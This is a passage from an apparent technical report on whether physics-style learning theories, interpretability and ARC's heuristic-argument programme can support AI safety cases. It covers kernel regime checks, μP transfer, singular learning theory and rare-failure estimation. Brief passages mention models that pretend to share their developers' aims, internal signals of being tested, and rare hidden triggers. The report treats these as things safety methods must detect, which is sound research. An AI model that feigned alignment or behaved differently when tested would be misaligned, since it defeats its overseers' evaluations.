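The kernel is a useful baseline because theorists can solve it completely. Simon and colleagues note that linearized networks reproduce several puzzling facts about real ones, including scaling laws and a tendency to learn simple functions. The infinite-width limit can also be accurate for small networks. Jacot and colleagues trained networks 50 neurons wide on four points of a circle and found that their outputs varied from run to run much as the theory predicts. Arora and colleagues found that a kernel fitted to only 2,000 images was a good indicator of which network designs would do well on the full data, which could save developers some training runs.

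The kernel can also describe the later part of training. When Fort and colleagues froze it 15–45% of the way through, the result essentially matched full training. An assessor could therefore use a kernel taken from a partly trained network to study the rest of the run. Experiments by Vyas and colleagues give some reason for caution. The kernel kept improving at a steady rate on logarithmic scales, and no kernel taken from a fixed point in training matched the way the network improved with more data.

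Fine-tuning may be the most important case for safety, because developers do much of their safety training that way. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 and 2025 that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. The kernel here comes from the pretrained weights, so it already contains the features the model learned in pretraining. If safety training is nearly linear too, it mostly changes how the model uses those features and leaves them in place, including any dangerous ones. Researchers would need to check this prediction for each kind of fine-tuning, since a short run on a few thousand examples may stay close to linear when a long one does not.

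Finally, theorists can start from the kernel and add corrections for how it changes, as finite-width effective theory does. Some of these corrections allow the kernel to change but hold higher-order versions of it constant. In the networks that Vyas and colleagues studied, these higher-order versions also changed significantly.

### A regime check

Anyone with a network's weights from before and after training can check whether a kernel-based claim applies to it. They identify the quantity that the theory holds constant, measure how much it changed during training, and compare that change with a limit written down beforehand.

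For the neural tangent kernel, the quantity that should stay constant is the matrix $K$ on a chosen set of inputs, which must include inputs like those the claim covers. In the two-input example, the predicted answer on a new input was $(y_1+y_2)/3$. If that input's kernel values with the training inputs rose from 1 to 2 while the training matrix stayed the same, the formula would give twice that answer, but a check on the training inputs alone would miss the change.

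The measurement takes fairly little computation. With 25 inputs, as Goldblum and colleagues used, and one output of interest, it requires 25 gradients and 325 inner products at each point in training. The distance formula then gives the change in shape, and the ratio of the two kernels' sizes gives the rescaling. Measuring at several points in training is worthwhile because a kernel can change early and then settle.

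No single limit on the kernel distance suits every claim. In the network that learned to prefer $x_1$, the kernel on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ went from equal weights to a ratio of two to one, yet the distance between the two kernels is only about 0.05. A limit of 0.1 would have accepted this network even though it had plainly learned a feature.

Some claims imply a limit on how far the kernel can change. The overall training error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above $c$. In the two-input example that eigenvalue starts at 1, so if a developer claims only a rate of $e^{-t/2}$, it can fall by half before the bound no longer guarantees the claim.

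For claims about new inputs, the developer has to set the limit on kernel movement by experiment. The developer could train a few dozen small networks, record how far each kernel moved and how wrong each prediction was, and find the distance at which the errors start to take up a meaningful part of the claim's safety margin. The safety case might then state that the estimate no longer holds if the kernel distance on 25 named prompts exceeds 0.02. As with any limit drawn from small networks, someone has to show that it also applies to the large one.

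The developer can compute the criterion $\kappa$ before training, because it depends only on the starting weights and the data. A very small value means that training will be lazy, at least for a while. Training can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is large, so in that case the developer has to measure the kernel.

The same procedure works for other theories. For example, the quadratic calculation of when gradient descent diverges assumes the curvature of the loss stays constant, so we can check whether it applies to a network by measuring the curvature during training.

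## Testing physics-style theories of training and generalization by their predictions

A regime check can rule a theory out for a given network, but a theory that passes may still predict badly. When no theorem covers real networks, the evidence for a theory has to come from experimental tests of its predictions. Three theories of neural networks have made enough predictions to grade: one about finite width, one about learning rates and one about the complexity of solutions.

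### Finite-width effective theory

Kernel theory describes infinitely wide networks, while the layers of real ones are hundreds or thousands of neurons wide. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, treat the difference as a series of corrections in powers of one over the width $n$:

$$p(f) = p_0(f) + \frac{p_1(f)}{n} + \frac{p_2(f)}{n^2} + \dots$$

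Here $p(f)$ is the probability distribution of the trained network's output over random starting weights, and $p_0$ is that distribution at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida keep only the first correction to $p_0$, which is enough to capture feature learning. The corrections grow with the depth $L$ as well, so their size depends on $L/n$, the ratio of depth to width. The first correction should suffice when this ratio is small, but when it is much greater than 1, networks vary too much from one random start to the next for any simple description to work. Roberts and Yaida expect the ratio to be small for most practical networks.

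A network without nonlinearities shows where $L/n$ comes from. With suitably scaled random weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with average 1 and variance $2/n$. After $L$ layers, the squared length has an average of 1 (relative to its starting value) and a variance of

$$\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{L} - 1 \approx \frac{2L}{n}$$

Infinite-width theory predicts a variance of zero. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the true value is 0.219 and the first correction gives 0.2. If the width doubles, the infinite-width theory's error falls by about half, from 0.219 to 0.105, while the corrected theory's error falls to about a quarter, from 0.019 to 0.005. This is a demanding test, because a formula that is close at one width by luck is unlikely to improve at the right rate. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the correction gives 2 and the true value is 6.2,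 so the approximation is no longer accurate.

Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas by experiment but left the plots out of their book, reasoning that readers could easily repeat the checks. A safety case should not omit such evidence, but others have since published some tests. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) calculates the first correction to the kernel and compares it with the average over 100,000 randomly initialized networks. The two agree closely at widths above about 20. The paper also proves that with ReLU, a common nonlinearity, an input's average kernel value with itself needs no correction at any width, and the sampled networks matched this result.

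All these networks were untrained and had the simplest layered architecture. There is less evidence for trained networks, in which Vyas and colleagues found significant changes in quantities that such corrections treat as constant.

### Learning rates that transfer from small models to large ones

Developers can't afford to train a very large model many times to find the best learning rate, so many use the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, to predict it from small models.

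Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, however large or small the gradient. A neuron adds up contributions from $n$ inputs. Its starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel. But training moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes reinforce one another, and a single step changes the neuron's sum by about $n\eta$. To keep that change the same in a network $m$ times wider, the developer has to divide the learning rate of the hidden layers by $m$:

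$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m}$$

In experiments for *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate under the usual rules shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but under μP it hardly changed. The researchers then tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. They had predicted that the settings would work before they trained the large model, and an error would have been expensive.

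Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the rule independently on models with up to 10 billion weights. In most settings, the best base rate for the smallest model was also the best for larger ones, but the candidate rates in the main experiments were a factor of four apart, so a small drift would not have been visible. Transfer failed with some ordinary design choices, including the usual form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *u-μP* (2024) attributes part of the original success to an unusual set-up that used a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data. In standard language-model training, the best rate drifted with width until the researchers changed the weight decay and the normalization layers.

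*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) explains why weight decay matters so much for transferring learning rates between networks of different widths. μP's derivation assumes that weight changes align with the inputs much better than the weights themselves do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the network's width. In the paper's experiments, this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. The factor soon fell to about 1 at every width, and from then on wide and narrow networks needed weight changes of the same size relative to their weights. A variant called independent weight decay produces such changes by overriding μP's scaling. With the usual weight decay, which keeps μP's scaling throughout training, the learning rate transferred poorly.

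So the rule's prediction was right partly for the wrong reason. Developers still saved money, but they had no warning that a seemingly unrelated setting could make the prediction wrong. Anyone relying on a derivation to show that a system is safe should test its premises during training as well as its final prediction.

Developers used μP well before there was a formal proof that learning rates transfer. Kosson and colleagues note that several open language models used variants of μP and that the GPT-4 report cited the work. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives a formal proof for networks with many layers, which it tentatively describes as the first. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), the proof applies to networks without nonlinearities that are trained on all their data at every step. It shows that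 the best learning rate converges as width grows, but transfer is useful only if the rate gets close to its limit at widths that are practical to train. In experiments for *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best rate at width 128 was already nearly the best for larger networks.

A rule that researchers choose after seeing the results deserves less credit. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) divides the hidden learning rate by $m^{3/4}$, so a network 16 times wider gets one eighth of the rate instead of one sixteenth. The exponent is midway between two theoretical extremes, and the paper adopts it because it gives perfect transfer and fits measurements. It may well be right, but testing it requires networks other than the ones used to choose it.

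### Singular learning theory

The complexity $\lambda$ in singular learning theory's formula for the odds between two solutions is called the local learning coefficient. It describes how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, roughly,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

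With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the acceptable settings form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is highly degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights leave it nearly as good. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits Lau and colleagues with a proof that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, so it doesn't depend on how an analyst writes down the weights.

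Singular learning theory offers an explanation of why huge networks generalize. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains that in the classical formula, the extra error on new data grows with the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights should do badly. The theory replaces the number of weights in the formula with a quantity based on $\lambda$, which can be much smaller.

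Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones, $w^*$, and measuring how much the loss $L$ rises on average. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A further setting pulls the samples back towards $w^*$, and it can change the answer. For a loss of $w^2$, a pull as strong as the loss itself reduces the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, which is the correct value for $w^4$. An assessor would have to see the estimate stay the same over a range of settings before trusting it.

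*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reviews the evidence. In small transformers, changes in $\lambda$ during training mark stages of learning, and a version of $\lambda$ restricted to parts of a network distinguishes components whose roles researchers already knew. Others had already applied these methods to models with up to 9 billion weights, but they had no independently identified mechanism to compare their results with and had not shown that $\lambda$ measures something different from Fisher information, an older measure of how much each weight matters.

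Real training isn't Bayesian, so Hoogland treats the theory's calculations as a source of predictions to test on real networks. This is a reasonable way to use an idealization, but each new prediction needs its own test.

### Learning mechanics and the case for a science of safety

Simon and colleagues see work of this kind as the start of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics, and offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, large networks simplify in infinite limits, and simple empirical laws such as scaling laws describe whole training runs. Theorists have also learned to separate the effects of settings such as width and learning rate, and different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The similarity between networks matters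 most to an assessor, who needs results from one network to carry over to another. But Simon and colleagues caution that how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

They apply their demand for stated limits to learning-rate transfer, whose theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works in practice. On safety, they argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They think theory could identify which quantities to measure, but don't claim that theory could certify a model as safe.

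They consider the objection that theorists have tried for decades without success, and answer that large networks now supply far more phenomena to explain, that experiments are quick, and that mature sciences also took decades. They also consider the objection that language models are too complicated, and reply that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. Learning-rate transfer supports this reply, but a partial theory helps a safety case only if it covers the part of the process that the safety claim is about.

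Another objection is that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology, and think all three are necessary. They also respond to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved in the work and, more convincingly, argue that people who oversee AI need a theory they can follow, whoever discovers it.

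Hoogland develops the steam-engine analogy that *You Are What You Eat* also uses. After a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also called for research into how engines behave at higher pressures. Hoogland compares the valves to today's AI guardrails and the pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and argues that guardrails and evaluations will not be enough as AI systems grow more powerful.

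The story is at least as good an argument for interim measures as for theory, since the committee could recommend valves and pressure tests without any thermodynamics. It also doesn't help AI developers decide which theory to trust.

### Looking inside the network

Claims about a specific behaviour often depend on what a network contains. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features a network represents and the circuits that compute with them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and ask whether such understanding makes models safer. They think it is needed because training and testing based on behaviour alone are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they find it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial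 or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. One failure mode they list is that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, can produce different features when rerun from a different random start.

Interpretability can give good evidence that something is present in a model, but its evidence of absence, which safety cases usually need, is much weaker. If researchers find a signal that tracks whether a model is being tested, and altering the signal changes the model's behaviour, the model very probably uses it. If they find no such signal, the model may still have one in a form their tools miss.

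Greenspan and colleagues want to limit how much a partial description can miss. They borrow from renormalization, a method physicists use to average away fine detail in steps while tracking which quantities grow and which shrink. A quantity whose influence halves at each step has about a thousandth of it left after ten, so a physicist can usually ignore it. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees, or at least diagnostic tests, that show when the fine detail in a network is equally negligible.

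In the forbidden-token example, suppose a coarse description puts the token's score at least 3 points below the best alternative for every prompt in some class. If the discarded detail can never shift that gap by more than 2 points, the network never outputs the token on those prompts. If 2 points is only the typical shift, a larger shift on some prompt could still make the network output the token. The typical shift would not reveal a response to one rare trigger, because that response has almost no effect on ordinary text.

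The February 2026 paper is a research agenda and does not yet offer bounds of this kind. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks strictly satisfy the physicists' conditions, and they have not yet decided what should serve as scale. Candidates include the length of text a feature depends on and the level of noise in an image generator.

### Predicting averages when safety depends on rare behaviour

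The main objection to using these theories for safety is that they mostly predict aggregates such as the loss, which a rare failure barely changes. Even a theory that predicts a whole distribution can be accurate in the middle and wrong in the tails.

If the network without nonlinearities discussed earlier has ten hidden layers of 600 neurons, $L/n$ is only 1/60. Infinite-width theory predicts that its output before training follows a bell curve over the random starting weights. With the first finite-width correction, the predicted chance of an output more than one standard deviation above average is about 1% lower. For outputs more than five standard deviations above average, the correction raises the predicted chance from one in 3.5 million to about one in a million. The true chance is about one in 600,000, so the corrected estimate is about 40% too low for these rare outputs, though the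 corrected theory is nearly exact for ordinary ones.

Still, the correction removed most of the error, and a tenfold safety margin would easily cover the rest. Theorists can therefore predict some rare events if they develop the theory with those events in mind and check the tail separately. But this example concerns random starting weights, while safety claims are usually about the rare inputs of one trained network. Methods that work from that network's own weights address such claims more directly.

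Theories of aggregates may also help investigators decide where to look. If a change in $\lambda$ marks when a network acquires new internal structure, a developer can compare the versions saved just before and after the change. Simon and colleagues add that theory could test the assumptions behind interpretability, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Knowing when that assumption holds would make a failed search for a dangerous feature more informative.

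### A grading scale

An assessor can grade a theory on four criteria, scoring each 2 for clear support from published tests, 1 for partial or mixed support, and 0 for little or none.

- **Advance prediction.** Theorists fixed the prediction, including any adjustable constants, before seeing the results.
- **Shrinking error.** The error falls at the rate the theory predicts as width, data or some other quantity grows.
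- **New systems.** The prediction holds for networks unlike those that theorists used to build the theory.
- **Safety relevance.** The theory predicts the quantity in the safety claim, or one with a tested connection to it.

| Theory | Advance prediction | Shrinking error | New systems | Safety relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-width theory | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning-rate transfer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
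| Singular learning theory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rating for finite-width theory is based on results for untrained networks. Learning-rate transfer gets a lower rating because its premise fails early in training and some common network designs break it. Singular learning theory rates well on relevance because it concerns which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns, which test scores can't determine.

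Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a theory with 0 for safety relevance can't support a safety claim, however high its other marks are, and even a highly relevant theory lends little support if nobody has tested its predictions.

An experiment that takes fairly little compute, using the networks that check brackets, could improve singular learning theory's record of predictions. Researchers would add a few training strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so that counting brackets has a slightly higher loss than tracking their order. They would estimate $\lambda$ for one network that counts and one that tracks order, calculate how much data should make tracking more likely than counting, and publish the figure. Then they would train 50 new networks on each of several amounts of data and see how many learn to count brackets rather than track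 their order. If the switch happened at the predicted amount of data, they could try the same test on a task where one of the two solutions is unsafe.

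## Building a heuristic argument and revising it when it fails

Finite-width theory, learning-rate transfer and singular learning theory each make their own approximations, so an assessor has to test each set separately. Proofs, by contrast, all follow the same general rules of logic. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked whether non-rigorous reasoning could have general rules too. ARC hopes to use such rules to explain how neural networks behave.

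They started from something mathematicians already do. If we know the averages of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how they are related, a natural estimate for the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Under the presumption of independence, we treat $X$ and $Y$ as independent by default, but we should revise the estimate when someone points out a connection between them. In the arguments that Christiano and colleagues study, every other step is ordinary deduction.

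### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. Which numbers are prime is not random, but suppose we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent events. The chance of both is then $1/(\ln x)^2$. Summing this chance over every $x$ up to a billion gives a prediction of about 2.59 million twin pairs. The true count is 3,424,506, so the estimate is 24% too low.

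The estimate is wrong because small divisors connect the two events. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but $x$ and $x+2$ are both odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For $x$ and $x+2$ the probability is only 1/3, so we should then multiply by 3/4. For any prime $p$ above 2, the correction is

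$$\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2}$$

The corrections for all primes multiply to about 1.32. The prediction becomes 3,425,308 pairs, only 802 more than the true count.

Proofs are far behind. According to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), the best result in early September 2026 was a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186.

The uncorrected method can also fail completely. For the pairs $x$ and $x+1$, it again predicts about 2.59 million pairs of primes below a billion. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

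### A heuristic that misled

That mistake is easy to spot, but Christiano and colleagues also describe one that is much harder to find. The equation $a^3+b^3=c^3$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, although a heuristic argument suggests that it does. Suppose $b$ is no larger than $a$. Then $a^3+b^3$ lies between $a^3$ and $2a^3$, a range of $a^3$ numbers that contains about $0.26a$ cubes. If $a^3+b^3$ is as likely to be a cube as any other number in the range, the chance is about $0.26/a^2$ for each $b$, or $0.26/a$ for all values of $b$ together. The sum of $0.26/a$ over all $a$ grows without limit, so the argument gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist.

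Testing would have given only weak evidence against the estimate. The argument predicts about three solutions with $a$ and $b$ up to a million, but if solutions turned up at random, a search would still find none about 5% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one, which means that solutions for different values of $a$ are not independent. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so there are no large solutions because there are no small ones.

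The same kind of argument worked better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that the sum of three positive fourth powers is never a fourth power. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread counterexamples, and mathematicians found some in 1988. The smallest is $95800^4+217519^4+414560^4=422481^4$.

Christiano and colleagues consider the failure for cubes unusual, but nobody seems to have measured how often such arguments fail. They sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but this measures only how widely the method applies.

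### Heuristic estimators

A program can check a formal proof and accept or reject it, but it can't assess a statement without a proof. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It needs a set because a new argument can overturn an old one, whereas a single valid proof settles whether a statement is true.

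Consider two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If each unit's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. If we know of no connection between the units, we can treat their outputs as independent and estimate their average product as $0.399 \times 0.399 \approx 0.159$. Suppose we then learn that both units read the same input $x$. Their product is then $x^2$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so its average is 0.5.

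If the second unit instead takes $-x$ as input, one of the two outputs is always zero, so the average product is 0, even though each unit still has an average output of 0.399. The true answer can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the units are connected, and the calculation that gave 0.159 can't be used to determine which value is correct.

Averaging the units' product over random inputs would also count as a heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues are more interested in estimators that deduce the answer from the structure of the calculation. Sampling would show that the average product is 0.5 but not that a shared input is the reason, and it is very slow when the event of interest is rare.

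### What a good estimator should do

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimator never returns a negative estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
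- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- Unless an argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

These six properties are harder to satisfy than they look. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the range proved for a quantity. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so their sum is 1. But the estimator returns 1/2 for each product, so its four estimates sum to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, which tracks selected correlations through a calculation, sometimes gave a negative average for a squared quantity.

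They chose not to require that every valid argument improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof made the estimate worse.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it is 78, which is exact. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its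 next estimate to be 90. If it already had reason to expect 90.5, its current estimate should be 90.5 too. In symbols, for a quantity $Y$, a set of arguments $\Pi$ and a smaller set $\Pi'$ drawn from it, the estimator $\mathbb{G}$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

Probability theory has the same rule for averages, the law of iterated expectations. In a related condition, the error in one estimate should be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or some of them. Otherwise we could use the other estimate to improve the first.

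But a programmer could satisfy the equation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator's own output, without improving the estimator's reasoning. The 2024 paper therefore also considers requiring the errors to average zero over a chosen population of problems. In one simple case, finding the right weights for combining two estimates is computationally intractable. In another, the combined estimate can be negative even though the quantity being estimated cannot. The choice of population is also arbitrary. The paper concludes that none of its versions of the principle is satisfactory.

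Researchers still have no accepted rule for combining heuristic arguments, or for handling ones that someone has picked to mislead. A developer can't run a heuristic argument through a checker as it could a formal proof, so experts have to judge whether the argument is sound and whether it leaves out anything important.

### The no-coincidence principle

Those experts can be more confident if people can find overlooked structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 11% of π's digits were 3s, we would expect to find an explanation.

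In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should split about evenly between the two remainders, but the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so slightly more of the primes themselves should leave remainder 3. According to ARC, the only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude have since proved that hypothesis and a generalization, which may establish part of what the proof assumes.

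The principle doesn't apply to every oddity. Hilton points out that if it takes ten bits to specify a possibility that has a 1% chance of being true, there are about 1,000 such possibilities, and we should expect about ten to be true by luck. An analyst who searches a network for strange patterns has to allow for finding some by luck.

### A version about circuits

ARC turned the principle into a conjecture that someone could in theory refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which apply a fixed sequence of simple logical operations to a string of bits and always give different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit has $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The coincidence occurs when no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

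There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n=10$, this probability is about $10^{-445}$. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

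The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, which reads a circuit and a short explanation and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some short explanation makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

An explanation can make a property more likely without proving it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Knowing this raises the probability that the circuit has the property from almost zero to about 37%. The verifier has to accept such circuits because some of them have the property, even though most do not.

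The conjecture is a weaker version of the claim that NP = coNP, which is an open question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate can confirm a "yes", and coNP is the class for which one can confirm a "no". A single counterexample shows that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that a circuit has it requires ruling out every possible counterexample, and most computer scientists doubt that such claims always have short proofs. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The conjecture instead allows the verifier to be wrong about 1% of random circuits, which makes it much more plausible.

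To refute the computational no-coincidence conjecture, one would have to show that every fast verifier either misses some circuit with the property or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Finding a single circuit that has the property for no known reason would not be enough, because a programmer could hard-code it into the verifier. But Neyman notes that a refutation could show that each verifier misses some circuit without identifying which. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives stronger versions of the conjecture from the original and one extra assumption, so disproving a stronger version would show that the original or the assumption is false.

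The idea would also fail if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, since it would no longer be a coincidence. Hilton says that ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture. There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for hidden structure. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it is false, ARC may stop believing that neural networks can be explained in the sense ARC intends.

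### A version about wide networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. This version requires a network's outputs on different inputs to be almost independent. Using Roberts and Yaida's approximation, they showed that deep and very wide networks meet this requirement only if the nonlinearity averages zero over a bell curve. ReLU averages 0.399, so it fails. After one ReLU layer, the signals from two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.159/0.5, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output fixes this, as does using tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero.

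The conjecture concerns tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each +1 or −1, and $n$ outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. This doesn't look rare enough for the conjecture to hold as stated. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one input does. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Looking at only half of the outputs should repair the conjecture, because we would then expect about $2^{n/2}$ inputs to make them all negative.

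Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if a conjecture of this kind is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, and if it is false, that would suggest inscrutable networks are common. Either result would be only indirect evidence about a trained model, because its weights are far from random. Even if a short explanation always exists, it may be too hard to find.

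### How much confidence a heuristic argument deserves

A heuristic argument doesn't bound its own error. The argument that there are infinitely many twin primes gives a probability of 1, which accounts for chance in how the primes are distributed but not for a connection that everybody has overlooked. The argument about cubes also gave a probability of 1, and its conclusion was false.

Confidence therefore has to come from outside the argument, starting with the record of similar arguments. Suppose developers have made 50 estimates of the same kind for other networks, and 48 were within a factor of two of the measured value. An assessor with no prior opinion should allow about a 1 in 17 chance that the next estimate will be off by more than that. The record must include failures and cover similar systems. The success of heuristic arguments about prime numbers is weak evidence about networks,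 because training adjusts all the weights together and so creates dependencies among them.

Searching for overlooked structure and finding none also raises confidence in the argument, if the search would probably have found it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument misses some important connection. If the search would find such a connection 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. Developers could measure the success rate by planting known connections in test networks and asking analysts who don't know about them to search.

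Direct tests are the best check where they are possible. The twin-prime formula predicts millions of pairs, so even a small systematic error would show up in the count. The argument about cubes predicted only about three solutions below a million, so finding none proved little. Claims about rare AI failures are more like the argument about cubes, because they predict too few events for a direct test to show much.

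Developers can still build a track record by testing their estimates on failures common enough to count. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 towards the more concrete goal of understanding network outputs better than random sampling allows. Researchers can compare such estimates with measured values before relying on them for failures too rare to measure.

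## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center wants to use a network's weights to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by testing. In November 2025 it proposed that these calculations should be at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of compute.

### The matching sampling principle

If a network's output is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, its average output is its failure rate. Testers who average the outputs of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs can expect a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has an estimator with three properties:

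- It takes no more time than those runs would, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is no larger on average.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

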